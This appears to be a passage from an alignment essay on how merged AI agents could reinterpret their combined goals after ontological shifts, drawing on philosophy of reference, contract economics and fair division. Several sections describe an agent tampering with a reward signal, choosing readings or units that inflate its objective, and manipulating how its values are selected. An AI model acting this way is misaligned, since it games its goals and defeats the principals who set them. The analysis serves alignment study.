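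Schloeder takes the point further than LaPorte, using the discovery of isotopes. In 1913 the chemist Frederick Soddy reported that some substances with identical chemical behaviour differed in atomic weight. One of them, a product of radium decay then known as Radium G, behaved exactly like lead but had a calculated weight of 206.0, compared with 207.1 for ordinary lead. Soddy sometimes wrote that such substances were lead, and sometimes that they were distinct elements sharing a place in the periodic table. Chemists used both ways of speaking for about a decade, until they settled on "isotopes of an element". Schloeder finds no sign that anyone argued about what "lead" had really meant, and concludes that its meaning had left the question open. The philosopher Friedrich Waismann called this feature of words their open texture.

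Open texture differs from vagueness, which involves borderline cases. A purer sample or a better instrument would not have helped Soddy. Schloeder also thinks that Field's partial reference settles too much. If "Radium G is lead" was neither true nor false, chemists would have had to respect that fact, and they would have had a reason to drop the word. But they seem to have been free to choose any of the options.

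A causal theorist can answer that a fact about meaning may exist even if nobody consults it, and that the chemists may have cared more about a tidy periodic table. Schloeder replies that they would then have been willing to make a true sentence false for convenience, which is bad science. That seems too harsh, since the chemists knew the weights and the reactions whichever words they used. Perhaps they did not argue because nothing depended on the answer. Two parties whose resources depended on it would have had reason to argue.

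Even "gold", which seemed a safe term, has some open texture. In 1945 Waismann imagined a substance that passes every chemical test for gold but emits a new kind of radiation. Reactors make something much like it, gold-198, half of which decays into mercury in under three days. Chemists call it gold, but Party B, which wants gold, might well disagree.

Even if the causal theory is wrong about ordinary language, the parties can still agree to use it. A could deposit a piece of nephrite, add a piece of jadeite as a foil, and stipulate that "jade" means the first mineral and not the second. That would settle what "jade" means, but A can supply the foil only if it already knows there are two minerals. A chemist in 1900 who deposited a bar of lead and named it as an element would have left Soddy's question open, because "element" could itself mean two things.

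### Extending a goal in several defensible ways

In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, a podcast interview, the researcher Stuart Armstrong approaches the problem from machine learning. He uses "model splintering" for what happens when the concepts behind a goal break down, and "concept extrapolation" for extending the goal beyond that point. Small changes are easy to handle, since a repainted car is still a car. After a large change, the old concept may have several possible successors. Temperature, for example, began as a matter of what feels hot or cold. One successor is the physical quantity that relates energy to entropy, and another is the sensation that neuroscientists study. Armstrong thinks physics is a misleadingly easy example because its concepts usually have one clear successor, whereas human values are not approximations to some exact set of values that we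 could discover.

Armstrong's company, Aligned AI, turned this into a test. It labelled pictures of smiling faces "happy" and others "sad", and printed the matching word on each picture, so a classifier can succeed by using either the face or the word. When it is later given smiling faces with "sad" printed on them, it has to detect that the two features now give different answers and propose both readings. A simpler version shows one handwritten digit above another, with two zeros labelled "zero" and two ones labelled "one". People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but a classifier could also use any curve of either digit. The new, unlabelled pictures determine which features matter. If the top and bottom digits differ in those pictures, they are the candidates, but if the left and right halves differ, the candidates are the halves instead.

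Armstrong reported that standard training methods could produce the alternative readings, but gave no scores. A related failure occurred in CoinRun, a simple video game in which the coin always lay at the far right during training. Agents learned to run right and ignored the coin when it was elsewhere. Armstrong hoped to apply the same methods to this problem. These are small tests of whether a system can list the readings of its goal, which is easier than choosing between them. But the digit test matters for a merger because it suggests that the available readings depend on what the agent happens to discover, so two merged agents with identical goals could end up with different lists.

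Armstrong provisionally suggests that an agent avoid choosing between readings. It could give every reasonable reading some weight, with diminishing returns to each, for example by adding up their logarithms. Most people can't say how many human lives the *Mona Lisa* is worth, but nearly all the answers they might accept lead to a world with both art and people in it. Armstrong calls the method a placeholder, and it fails if two readings give the agent directly opposite goals.

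In the jade merger, such a mix would protect A from the worst outcome. But suppose the merged agent spends half its effort on A's goal and divides that half equally between nephrite and jadeite. If A would on reflection have wanted only one of them, half of A's share is wasted. B loses nothing as long as the two readings share A's original weight, but giving each reading the full weight would increase A's influence at B's expense. Two parties with opposed interests need to settle this weighting, though Armstrong does not, because his subject is what humans would find acceptable.

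Even parties that agree completely may need to settle how their old wording applies once their understanding of the world changes. In *Science-informed normativity*, Richard Ngo imagines two deontologists, people who hold that some acts are wrong whatever their results. Both make sacrifices to avoid coercing others. They then come to see a person as a collection of subagents with different concerns, such as career, relationships and morality, and have to decide whether it is coercion when the moral subagent bullies the rest with guilt. One decides that only the coercion of other people matters. The other decides that inner coercion matters too, and lets morality push the other subagents around less. They started with almost the same values and improved their understanding in the same way, but ended up with very different values without either making a mistake.

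Ngo does not discuss merging, but the example shows a risk of it. If the two had merged beforehand with identical utility functions, every choice of weights would have produced the same compromise, so they could have accepted weights of 0.99 and 0.01 without objection. After the shift, those weights would decide almost everything. De Blanc's method would not help, because applying the same map to two identical functions gives identical results, which at least one of the deontologists would reject. An agent that had stored only the sum would not know there was a disagreement to resolve.

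Values can also converge. Ngo's other example pairs an egoist, who cares only about their own pleasure, with a utilitarian, who cares about everyone's. If both come to believe that personal identity is a matter of degree, the egoist has reason to care about other people who are partly the same person as them, which brings their values closer to the utilitarian's. Ngo regards the balance between convergence and divergence as an open question and offers the cases only as illustrations. Parties that can't tell whether their values will converge or diverge have a reason to be cautious about their present agreement.

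### A contract that avoids disputed terms

Human parties face a milder form of this problem whenever they sign a contract. *Lost in Translation*, a draft by the economists Grant, Kline and Quiggin (2006), illustrates it with a card whose top and bottom may each be black or white. Rowena will have an income of 1 if the card is white and 0 if it is black, and Colin the reverse. To insure each other, they agree that whoever gets the income will give half of it to the other. But Rowena sees only the top of the card and Colin only the bottom. If the top is black and the bottom white, both have nothing and both expect a payment. Neither is lying. The contract does not cover this case because neither of them has a concept of a card with two colours.

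The same economists built a fuller model in Grant, Kline and Quiggin (2012), *A matter of interpretation*. Its contracts consist of instructions such as "if test t is satisfied, do this, otherwise do that". A test is a statement that each party can check for itself, such as "the boulder is jade", and parties can combine tests with "and" and "not". A state is a complete list of test results, so two tests give four states. Both parties use the same words, but they may get different results from the same test.

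A test is conclusive for one party if, whenever that party judges it satisfied, it can be sure that the other will agree. A test is unambiguous if it is conclusive for both. The possibility-of-dispute set for a party in a given state contains every state that the other party might believe to be the actual one. Formally, a state s′ belongs to the set for s if it satisfies every conclusive test that s satisfies:

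D(s) = {s′ : every test that is conclusive for the party and true in s is also true in s′}

A contract is unambiguous if the parties will always agree on which action it requires, even when they disagree about the state.

Here is how this works for jade. Suppose that B has promised A a particular boulder and that each has a chip of it. The contract has to specify what B pays if it fails to deliver. Delivery is easy to check, so "B failed to deliver" is unambiguous. But A calls both minerals jade, while B calls only nephrite jade, and each knows that A's use is at least as broad as B's. When B judges the boulder to be jade, it can be sure that A agrees, so "the boulder is jade" is conclusive for B. It is not conclusive for A, because B may reject a stone that A accepts. For "the boulder is not jade", the positions are reversed. If B fails to deliver, the possibility-of-dispute sets are:

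| The party's own verdict | If the party is A, B might think | If the party is B, A might think |
|---|---|---|
| Jade | Jade or another stone | Jade |
| Another stone | Another stone | Jade or another stone |

A contract under which B pays more for missing jade is therefore ambiguous. The parties can avoid this ambiguity by setting one fixed sum that B pays for any missing boulder. Lawyers call such a sum liquidated damages.

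Grant and colleagues assume that a dispute turns into a war of attrition, in which neither side can count on more than the outcome it likes least. Before signing, a party values a contract c in state s as follows, where ε is the weight it puts on the worst interpretation:

V(c, s) = (1 − ε) · u(c, s) + ε · (the lowest u(c, s′) for any s′ in D(s))

Suppose a missing jade boulder leaves A with 20 units of wealth and any other missing boulder leaves it with 80. A's utility is the logarithm of its wealth, B cares only about its average payment, and both think the missing boulder is equally likely to be jade or other stone. If B pays 65 for jade and 5 for other stone, A always ends up with 85. If B pays a fixed 35, its average cost is the same, but A ends up with either 55 or 115. A values that gamble only as much as a guaranteed 79.5, so the varying payment is clearly better if neither party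 fears a dispute.

Now suppose both put a weight of 20% on the worst interpretation. A fears that it will judge a missing boulder to be jade and receive only 5 for it, so it values the varying payment the same as a guaranteed 75.2. B fears having to pay 65 for what it considers ordinary stone, so its expected cost rises to 41. Both now prefer the fixed 35, although it leaves A with a risk that B could have borne more easily. A switches to the fixed payment once its weight on the worst interpretation exceeds about 11%.

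The general result has the same logic. Grant and colleagues consider two risk-averse parties, neither of which can rule out any default state when guessing what the other will conclude. If both put enough weight on the worst interpretation, every efficient contract between them specifies a fixed payment on default. The payer expects to pay the highest sum in the contract and the recipient expects the lowest, so bringing the two sums together makes both feel better off. The proof's threshold for this weight is always above one half, which is very pessimistic, but fixed payments can be attractive well below it, as in the jade contract. With low enough aversion, efficient contracts vary the payment. The parties still share risk in states without a default, where the terms are clear.

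The result depends on the aversion to ambiguity. Grant and colleagues also analyse parties who can list every combination of what each might see and who share beliefs and a utility function. These parties can specify a payment for each combination, and a fixed payment is then never efficient if their losses vary.

Grant and colleagues assume that the parties know which tests are conclusive, an assumption that fits ontological shifts poorly. Before anyone had distinguished the two minerals, A and B would both have considered "jade" an unambiguous test and relied on it. The 2006 draft partly answers this with the point that people who have seen other contracts end in dispute may expect disputes without being able to describe them. Parties to a merger could likewise look at how often each kind of term has failed. They might then give little weight to the worst reading of "gold" and much more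 to the worst reading of "wellbeing".

### Dividing resources instead of combining goals

Grant and colleagues' argument also applies to mergers, though they don't discuss them. The parties cannot have a dispute after a complete merger, because only the merged agent is left to interpret their terms. But before signing, each party can still fear that the merged agent will choose the reading that party likes least. If they fear this enough, they should prefer a bargain whose terms they both expect to remain clear, even if that means giving up some of the gains from merging.

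The simplest example is to divide resources or territory by treaty instead of merging. Each party then interprets its own goals. If A's successor discovers that jade is two minerals and makes a poor choice between them, it wastes some of A's resources but none of B's. The two deontologists could likewise each follow their own view of coercion. The drawback is that every resource must go to one side, even if the other could make better use of it. The agents also have to keep watching each other, which merging was supposed to make unnecessary.

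The parties could instead merge and give each goal a fixed budget, such as 60% of the merged agent's energy for A's goal and 40% for B's. The bargain would divide resources rather than assign weights. One agent would still do all the work and could share information and equipment between the two projects. A bad reading of "jade" could waste A's budget but could not use any of B's.

Neither arrangement removes the need for shared terms, since the parties have to describe what they are dividing. A treaty that divides mass equally would face Field's problem. A boundary across the "accessible universe" depends on the cosmology that defines it, as Dai's example of the two AIs suggested. A discovery can also change what a resource is worth. Until physicists discovered fission in 1938, uranium was mostly a by-product of radium mining, and a party might have given away its share for almost nothing.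 Dividing resources still helps because the parties can choose a few well-tested terms for the treaty, whereas their goals contain whatever terms describe what they care about.

Liquidated damages also suggest a compromise between merging and dividing. The agent could normally pursue the weighted sum and switch to fixed budgets if a shift puts one of the terms in doubt. The trigger has to be unambiguous, just as the parties in the jade contract had to agree on whether B had delivered. "If the meaning of jade changes" would fail because the merged agent would have to interpret that clause too. "If any two readings on the agent's list differ by more than 10% in the value they give to A" is better, provided the parties have also fixed how the agent compiles its list.

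### Goals defined by signals

A more radical way to avoid interpretation is to define goals by what the agent senses. If its sensors stay the same, the set of signals they can produce doesn't change when the agent adopts a new theory. De Blanc gives the example of AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical model of a universal agent, which always tries to maximise the numbers arriving through its reward channel. It could replace atoms with quantum fields in its world model and never need to translate its goal. For parties to a merger, signals also make excellent conclusive tests, because A and B might argue for ever about whether a stone is jade, but not about whether a certain meter shows 7.

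De Blanc rejects such goals because a signal is only a proxy for what the agent's builders want, and the agent may manipulate whatever produces it. If A's goal is for a meter to show "jade", the easiest way to achieve it is to tamper with the meter. A merged agent could therefore satisfy A's goal perfectly with almost none of its resources and spend the rest on B's. If both goals were defined by signals, the agent could satisfy both as specified without producing anything either party wanted.

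Armstrong is more hopeful about the gap between the signal and what it stands for. If designers train an AI on videos of happy people, the reading "produce videos like these" will always fit the data perfectly. But "make actual people happy" should come close behind for any AI with a good world model, and far ahead of readings that involve share prices or the moons of Jupiter. Designers might therefore rule out the signal itself and take the next best reading. Armstrong describes this as a strong belief that nobody has yet proved. The approach would also depend on interpretation again, because the agent would have to decide what the signal stood for.

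### Asking the parties again

The parties might rely less on old wording by arranging to replace it. Pram and Schipper's procedure, in which a mediator pools what participants are aware of and lets them revise their reports, has this aim. One of their examples shows why a single round of questions isn't enough. Two people bid for an object in an auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid. The first values it at 2. The second would value it at 3 but is unaware of one of its features, and so bids 1. The first bidder wins, pays 1 and gains 1. If that bidder had mentioned the feature, the second would have won and the first would have gained nothing. The object goes to the wrong person because the first bidder, who is the only one able to point out the feature, gains by not mentioning it.

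The procedure's reward for raising a new consideration removes this temptation. The mediator who runs Pram and Schipper's procedure can't promise particular outcomes in situations that nobody has thought of, a difficulty that any translation rule would share. The mediator therefore promises only that the outcome will have the highest total value, which a court could check afterwards. Parties to a merger could likewise commit to a way of choosing readings without trying to list them.

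The procedure needs someone to ask because earlier answers do not determine the new ones. In another of Pram and Schipper's examples, a builder estimates the cost of a project as 23 for item a and 41 for item b, a total of 64. A rival then mentions item c, which the builder had missed. The builder might add 15 for c, for a new total of 79, or might add some other amount. Removing c from any of these estimates leaves the same original list, so that list cannot determine what the builder would charge for c. A's old utility function has the same defect, since its value for jade does not determine the values of the two minerals.

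After a merger the parties no longer exist, and even copies of them would first have to learn the new ontology. As Ngo's deontologists show, a party's answer might depend on details of how it comes to understand the change. The copies would also have a reason to exaggerate. Once jade has split into two minerals, A's copy would gain influence by claiming that both are worth far more than jade was. The payments that keep Pram and Schipper's participants honest assume that an extra unit of payment is always worth the same, but the copies would have to pay in something like energy or mining effort, which may have diminishing returns. Keeping the copies would also give up part of the saving that Dai expected from merging, because the agent would again depend on others who know things it does not and may have reasons to hide them.

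## Who gains when a term splits, vanishes or is redefined

The reading of "jade" also determines how much of the merged agent's effort goes to gold, so a copy of party A would have a reason to exaggerate the value of both minerals. The size of the effects depends on the parties' utility functions, but a small example shows their direction. Neither Dai nor de Blanc gives such an example, so the figures below are deductions from the weighted sum, not published results.

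### One bargain under several readings

Suppose that the merged agent has 100 units of resources and can turn each unit into a tonne of jade or a tonne of gold. Each party's utility is the square root of its tonnage, and the weights are equal. With j tonnes of jade and g tonnes of gold, the agent maximises:

0.5√j + 0.5√g, where j + g = 100

It moves resources until one more unit would add the same amount to the sum on either side. This happens at 50 tonnes each, which gives each party a utility of √50, or 7.07. More generally, if one unit of resources produces k_A tonnes of what A wants and k_B tonnes of what B wants, A's share of the resources is:

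w_A² · k_A / (w_A² · k_A + w_B² · k_B)

The agent then revises its ideas about jade. The last column of the table gives A's utility if the parties had signed a treaty and taken 50 units each instead of merging. B's utility under the treaty is always 7.07.

| What happens to "jade" | Resources spent on A's goal | A's utility | B's utility | A's utility under a treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 50 | 7.07 | 7.07 | 7.07 |
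| Either mineral counts, and one costs half as much as jade did | 66.7 | 11.55 | 5.77 | 10 |
| Only one mineral counts, and it costs twice as much | 33.3 | 4.08 | 8.16 | 5 |
| The minerals become two terms with the full weight each | 66.7 | 11.55 | 5.77 | 10 |
| The minerals become two terms with half the weight each | 33.3 | 4.08 | 8.16 | 5 |
| The term vanishes | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| A new unit doubles A's utility numbers | 80 | 8.94 | 4.47 | 7.07 |

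If A wants each mineral for its own sake, its utility is the sum of two square roots, and the agent can spread its effort over both, so returns diminish more slowly. If each mineral gets the full old weight, A gains as much as it would if the cost of jade halved. Splitting the old weight equally between the minerals, which looks like the neutral choice, makes A lose a third of its resources, the same loss as if the cost of jade doubled. To keep resources divided 50/50, each mineral needs a weight of 0.5/√2, or about 0.354.

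In the last row, the agent starts to measure jade in quarter-tonnes, having discovered nothing new about what A wants. Every jade figure becomes four times as large, and its square root doubles. Unless someone corrects A's function, the agent spends 80 units on jade. A's utility, which the table gives on the old scale, rises from 7.07 to 8.94 for no good reason.

### When a cheaper goal costs the other party

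B's utility falls from 7.07 to 5.77 when A's goal becomes easier to satisfy, even though the agent could produce as much jade as before and have resources left over for gold. If the agent kept the 50/50 division, A would have 10 and B would still have 7.07. Moving another 16.7 units to A's goal adds 1.55 to A's utility and takes 1.30 from B's, which raises the sum. The weights set the rate at which the agent trades one party's utility against the other's, and the same resources used for jade now yield more utility than before.

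This result depends on how fast returns diminish. The next table repeats two of the calculations for other utility functions, where x is the tonnage. The neutral weight is the weight each mineral needs after a split to keep the division at 50/50.

| Each party's utility | Neutral weight for each mineral | Resources spent on A's goal if its cost halves | Effect on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| x^0.9 | 0.467 | 99.8 | Loses almost everything |
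| √x | 0.354 | 66.7 | Loses |
| ln x | 0.25 | 50 | None |
| −1/x | 0.125 | 41.4 | Gains |

The outcome depends on whether returns diminish faster than under logarithmic utility. If they do, A soon has enough jade, and the agent spends some of the savings on gold. The neutral weight ranges from a quarter of the old weight to nearly all of it, so the parties cannot pick a safe rule for splits without knowing the shape of the utility functions.

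A shift can also reveal that A already has some of what it wants. Suppose a new definition of jade covers 20 tonnes of stone that the agent had put aside as worthless. With square-root utilities, the agent spends 40 units on jade and 60 on gold, and each party ends up with 60 tonnes and a utility of 7.75. A discovery like this helps B because adding to A's stock lowers the value of the next tonne of jade. B would lose if the agent instead found a way to produce jade with less effort, since the next unit of effort spent on jade would then be more valuable.

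Economists have studied a related problem in fair division. *Can everyone benefit from growth?* (1988) proves that no rule for dividing resources can always be efficient, make everyone better off when there is more to divide, and leave everyone at least as well off as an equal split. With only one resource, an equal split meets all three requirements. The conflict therefore arises only when there are several resources that the parties value differently, which is also when merging has the most to offer.

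With three or more parties, a shift in one party's term can also affect the others. *Welfare-domination under preference-replacement* (Thomson, 1999) surveys a solidarity requirement that when some people's preferences change, everyone else should gain together or lose together. Thomson considers this requirement appropriate when nobody deserves credit or blame for the change, which is normally true of a discovery about minerals.

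The weighted sum sometimes passes this test. Add a party C that wants silver and has the same weight and kind of utility function as the others, so that each party gets a third of the resources. If jade takes half as many resources to obtain, A's share rises to 50 units, and B's and C's shares each fall from 33.3 to 25. But suppose the agent instead discovers that every tonne of gold it mines also yields a tonne of stone that counts as jade. Mining gold now serves two parties, so the agent puts 80 units into it and 20 into silver. A and B get 80 tonnes each, while C drops to 20, although the goals for gold and silver have not changed.

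Thomson shows that efficient rules can satisfy solidarity. One such rule makes every party exactly as well off as it would be with the same standard bundle of goods, and makes that bundle as large as possible. But in an economy with several divisible goods, no efficient rule can both satisfy solidarity and guarantee that nobody prefers someone else's share.

### Whether a separate party would have done any better

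A party that had refused to merge would have faced the same shift. If the only mineral that counts toward A's utility costs twice as much, that utility falls to 5 even under a treaty. The merger causes only the further drop to 4.08.

Merging makes these swings larger, but that alone is a weak objection to it. Suppose the resources needed to achieve A's goal are equally likely to halve or double. A would expect a utility of 7.5 under the treaty and 7.81 in the merger, because the merged agent puts more resources into jade when each unit requires fewer. B would expect 7.07 under the treaty and 6.97 in the merger. If B's goal faced the same risk independently, each party would expect 7.70 from merging, compared with 7.5 separately. The lowest possible utility would fall from 5 to 3.16, but the square-root utility function already accounts for each party's dislike of having little, so parties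 that maximise expected utility should accept the gamble.

The better objection is that a separate party would have chosen its own reading of "jade". Suppose that A, after learning about the two minerals, would have wanted only nephrite, which costs the same as jade did. The merged agent's translation rule counts both minerals, and jadeite costs half as much, so the agent spends 66.7 units on jadeite and mines no nephrite. A gets nothing it would have wanted, and B's utility falls to 5.77. Under the treaty, both would have had 7.07. A bad reading can therefore leave both parties worse off, and neither then has a reason to defend it.

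A separate party might also choose badly, and if the old wording doesn't settle the question, there may be no correct choice. But it would choose for its own reasons and suffer the consequences of any mistake itself. After a merger, the merged agent or whoever wrote the translation rule makes the choice. If B wrote the rule, it would do best to let any doubtful term lapse, since that would raise its utility to 10. A would prefer a rule that counts every possible successor of jade at full weight.

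The merged agent would not be a neutral judge either. If it treats the choice of reading as another way to increase its weighted sum, it will prefer the reading with the cheap mineral, which gives a sum of 8.66, to the one with the expensive mineral, which gives 6.12. It could raise the sum further, to 11.18, by measuring jade in quarter-tonnes.

Delaying the decision does not remove this incentive. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, describes a conflict between learning future values and following present ones, which gives an agent a motive to manipulate how its values are chosen. Suppose the parties agree that "jade" will mean whatever most gemmologists mean by it in ten years. A merged agent that already cares about the resulting sum has a reason to persuade gemmologists to use the word broadly. Armstrong also presents an "indifferent" agent that avoids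 the problem entirely. This suggests that a merged agent should expect neither to gain nor to lose from whichever reading is picked.

The parties could require the agent to choose a reasonable reading, but the terms of that requirement could also split or change. In *Science-informed normativity*, Ngo points out that one can always carry values over by pretending that the old ontology is still true, so agreement depends on limiting what counts as reasonable. Those limits rely on concepts such as belief and value, and psychologists have already found that people have several kinds of belief. Ngo expects standards of rationality to converge more than moral views do, partly because mathematical results keep narrowing what a rational agent can do. If so, the parties would be safer letting the agent judge which reading is rational than which is morally best, though its standards of rationality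 might still change after they sign.

### Why some values may be less stable than others

Ngo argues that some values fit into more sophisticated ontologies much better than others. If he is right, the parties to a merger will not face these risks equally. His example is a dislike of betting. According to coherence theorems, an agent that doesn't maximise expected utility will make choices that predictably lose it money. Ngo replies that one could describe the same agent as spending money on something it values, such as the pleasure of betting or of avoiding bets. These preferences are odd because every action under uncertainty is a kind of bet. Someone who sees this will find it hard to keep treating "not betting" as a basic value.

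Ngo worries that many human values are similar. In his account, they began as rules of thumb for satisfying innate drives, which were evolution's rough substitutes for reproductive success. People can say they now value these things for their own sake. But rules of thumb use limited, messy concepts, which are hard to keep caring about once people understand them deeply, especially on a large scale.

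Critics of the betting example objected that betting is still a good category. Buying groceries involves little risk for a moderate reward, while a bet involves high risk for a high reward, and someone can reasonably dislike only bets. They seem right about the ordinary meaning of the word. The example shows only that a concept can lose its special place in a theory of decisions, not that nobody could still care about it.

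For a merger, though, the outcome depends on which meaning the agent adopts. Suppose A wants the agent to place as few bets as possible, and the agent comes to count every action as a bet. If all its plans involve the same number of actions, they are all equally bad for A, so B's utility alone determines what the agent chooses. A party can therefore lose as much influence when a term comes to cover everything as when it refers to nothing.

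### Whether a merged agent would simplify its goals

An agent might also reorganise its values without an outside rule requiring it. In *Value systematization*, Ngo describes a process in which an agent comes to represent its old values as special cases of simpler and broader ones. Physicists similarly reorganised their beliefs when they made Newton's mechanics a special case of general relativity. The process trades simplicity against preserving existing values, which Ngo calls conservatism. His clearest example is utilitarianism, which replaces many moral intuitions with a concern for welfare and gives definite answers where the intuitions conflict or give no answer.

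Ngo writes about how a single AI might develop dangerous goals, but his account suggests that some parties to a merger would lose out. He says that when an agent's motives bargain with one another, they may form coalitions that leave others almost no power. Someone who valued honesty for its own sake might become a utilitarian and start lying whenever it is useful. Values can also become narrower. If an agent has brought all its values but one under a single principle, the remaining one will look disproportionately complicated, and the agent could simplify its goals a good deal by discarding it. In a merger of parties that want gold, silver, platinum and jade, the first three might become "precious metals", which would leave jade as the exception, however large its weight.

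Thane Ruthenis, who had argued that real values survive every ontological shift, doubted that an agent that values X, Y and Z would start to care about some W that generates them. The agent would have no reason to, since it doesn't care about W. It might use W to plan quickly, but it would keep checking the results against X, Y and Z. To value W itself, it would need a desire for simplicity strong enough to override those values. On this view, people who drift from loving particular friends to loving humanity have forgotten that the larger goal was only a means.

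Ngo replied that the old values are often too unclear to check against. Before Darwin, people had a vague idea that organisms suit their surroundings, and the theory of evolution changed that idea rather than just adding a more general one. Similarly, someone with two conflicting moral rules may have no way to decide between them until they find a broader principle. The two also disagreed about a party that wants a certain gear to keep turning. Ruthenis thought that understanding the rest of the machine would not affect this wish. Ngo answered that the gear wears down, so the party has to decide when it stops being the same gear, and may find it simpler to value whichever gear drives the piston. Ruthenis countered that the party would then be discovering what it had valued all along.

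Wei Dai asked why conflicting values need a remedy at all, since people constantly follow whichever feels stronger at the moment. Dai suggested that humans may simplify their morality because they need explicit values to reason with, or simple ones to display to their community. Philosophers may gain status from elegant theories. People may also have carried a taste for simplicity from science, where it works well, into values, where it may not. Dai was unsure whether any of this applies to AI. Jan Kulveit, another AI safety researcher, doubted that many self-described utilitarians have really systematised their values. He thought some of them were more like a confused verbal part of the mind fighting with the rest.

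Ruthenis's argument is convincing for an agent that explicitly maximises a weighted sum and knows what every term refers to. Such an agent would refuse to replace the sum with something simpler, because doing so would lower the sum. After an ontological shift, however, the sum no longer ranks every option, so the agent needs some way to rank the rest. If it favours simple interpretations of the old terms, a party whose term has a simple equivalent in the new ontology will keep its influence, whatever the parties wanted. The risk would be greater for a merged agent that was a trained neural network, because training tends to favour simple solutions.

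Ngo calls the idea very speculative, and direct evidence is scarce. The closest example he could find in AI was grokking, in which a neural network that already fits its training data suddenly gets much better at new cases if training continues. *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026) studied language models that repeatedly rewrote their own prompts, in 54 runs, nine per model. Three values appeared in most of every model's runs and were already there in the first version. Later versions mainly added values tied to context and experience, such as adaptability and care. This looks more like conservatism than simplification. But the models only revised a text and had no new theory of the world to adjust to, so the result is only weak evidence of what they would do if their concepts broke down.

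### Whether simple goals have a lasting advantage

The square-root example only partly supports the idea that, if complicated values are fragile, a party that wants something simple and physical is bound to win in the long run. Suppose that B's term is perfectly stable, while A's goal is equally likely to need half or twice as many resources for the same result. B's expected utility is then slightly lower than it would be without a shift, because stability protects the meaning of B's term but not the resources B gets.

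If A's term vanished, B's utility would be 10, so a 3.4% chance of this is enough to make up for B's expected loss from the changes in cost. Over many shifts, gains and losses from costs may roughly cancel out, but a vanished term may never return. If A's term had a 3% chance of vanishing at each shift, A would have a 46% chance of losing its influence within 20 shifts.

The merged agent could make such a loss permanent by deleting the affected goal. Ruthenis suggests that an agent might delete a value that is always outweighed, to save the effort of computing it. His example is a psychopath who would get a slight thrill from killing someone in public, but always cares more about money and power, and so conditions himself out of the urge. The deletion changes no choice as long as the agent's options and model of the world stay the same. But if a later discovery gave A's term a referent again,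 the agent would no longer value that referent. The parties could prevent this by requiring the agent to keep every original goal, even those that no longer affect its decisions.

It is also hard to tell in advance which goals are simple. The examples from de Blanc and Field show that a new theory can unsettle even terms as physical as temperature and mass. In *Value systematization*, Ngo argues that simplicity depends on the concepts an agent already uses to predict the world. Even a superintelligence would have concepts at many scales, so "maximising power" might be a simple goal for it, and "human flourishing" might not be much more complicated. A party that wants flourishing therefore need not lose to one that wants a certain arrangement of molecules. A party is helped by having a goal stated in a term that the merged agent will still need for its own purposes, whether or not that term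 belongs to physics.

### How parties might word their goals to gain an advantage

Before merging, each party has a reason to word its goal with future changes to the world model in mind, and the best wording depends on the translation rule. Suppose both parties have square-root utilities and equal starting weights, and one party's term later splits into ten equally resource-intensive parts. If the rule gives each successor the term's full weight, that party gets 10/11 of the resources, or 91%. It should therefore describe its goal with the coarsest term available, in the hope that the term will later split. If the rule instead divides the old weight equally among the successors, the party gets only 1/11, or 9%. It should then list as many distinctions as it can before signing, while it can still negotiate a weight for each.

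Broad wording can also help a party that would accept several things. If A would be happy with either mineral, it should say so, because the agent can then use whichever takes fewer resources to obtain. But A gains nothing by claiming to accept jadeite when it wants only nephrite. That claim may draw more resources away from gold, but the agent may use them to provide jadeite, which A doesn't want.

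B can respond by bargaining over the weights. If both parties know that jade will soon cost half as much, they can keep an equal split of resources by lowering A's weight to about 0.414 and raising B's to 0.586. A party therefore gains most from a shift that only it expects. If A secretly knows about the two minerals and accepts equal weights, it will end up with two thirds of the resources, and B will attribute its smaller share to bad luck.

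This gives a well-informed party a reason to keep quiet about weaknesses in the shared ontology. But if B suspects that A's central concept refers to nothing, B does best to let A sign, then have the merged agent investigate as soon as possible. Pram and Schipper's reward for raising new considerations would help, provided the parties use it before they merge.

Even honest parties may describe the same concern in ways that give it different weight. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, every model's behaviour reflected a concern for safety, but not every model listed safety among its values. The Claude models treated it as an operational guardrail, and one of them, Sonnet, did not name it as a value in any of its nine runs. If a merger took each party's goals from its own account of its values, safety would get some weight from the parties that listed it and none from those that took it for granted.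 A party should therefore check its draft for things it has always protected but never called a goal, because nobody else will have a reason to add them after the merger.

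## Whether any translation rule keeps the bargain intact

The parties would have less reason to manoeuvre over wording if some translation rule always kept their bargain intact. "Intact" can mean at least five things:

- Same weights: each party's utility function counts for as much as before.
- Same shares: each party's goal gets as large a part of the resources as before.
- Acceptable terms: each party would still have signed if it had known which shifts were possible.
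- No waste: in the new ontology, the agent could not do better for one party without doing worse for another.
- Same result by any route: the outcome depends on the ontology the agent ends up with, not on the theories it held along the way.

This section compares four translation rules. The agent can apply one shared map to all the parties' goals, as in de Blanc's method. It can judge each goal by its party's own model and let the goals' weights change, as Critch and Russell proposed. It can give each goal a fixed budget. Or it can work out which interpretation each party would have chosen for itself. The literature does not compare these rules, so the comparisons and worked figures here are deductions, but the theorems come from the works named with them.

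### Fixed weights and fixed shares

Suppose again that the merged agent has 100 units of resources and both parties have square-root utilities. Suppose also that two readings of "jade" are equally likely. Under the loose reading, party A's goal takes half as many resources as before, and under the strict one it takes twice as many.

| Bargain | A's average utility | B's average utility |
|---|---|---|
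| Equal weights | 7.81 | 6.97 |
| Equal shares | 7.50 | 7.07 |
| Weights of 0.492 for A and 0.508 for B | 7.71 | 7.07 |

If A's and B's terms are equally likely to shift, each party expects 7.39 from equal weights and 7.29 from equal shares, so both prefer equal weights. If only A's term might shift, B prefers equal shares. But A can persuade B to use weights by accepting a slightly lower one, as the last row shows. B then does very slightly better than with equal shares, and A still does clearly better.

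*Problems in the economic theory of insurance* explains why such weights exist. Any Pareto-optimal way for people to share risks maximises a weighted sum of their utilities, with positive weights that stay the same whatever happens. Equal shares do not maximise any such sum here, because another unit of resources adds 1.41 times as much to A's utility as to B's under the cheap reading, but only 0.71 times as much under the strict reading. Both parties can therefore expect to gain if A gets more under the cheap reading and B gets more under the strict one.

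Fixed weights and fixed shares agree for every change in the cost of jade only if A's utility is logarithmic. The value of another tonne is then inversely proportional to the tonnage A already has, which cancels out the change in cost.

Whether B would have accepted the terms also depends on when B is asked. Mongin and Pivato (2018) distinguish between preferences *ex ante*, before people know how things will turn out, and *ex post*, when they do. Ex ante, B accepts weights of 0.492 and 0.508. Ex post, if the cheap reading is right, B gets 5.90 and would have preferred equal shares. To rule out such regrets, the agent would have to give each party at least what half the resources would have brought it, whatever the agent discovers. With a single resource to divide, only equal shares do this.

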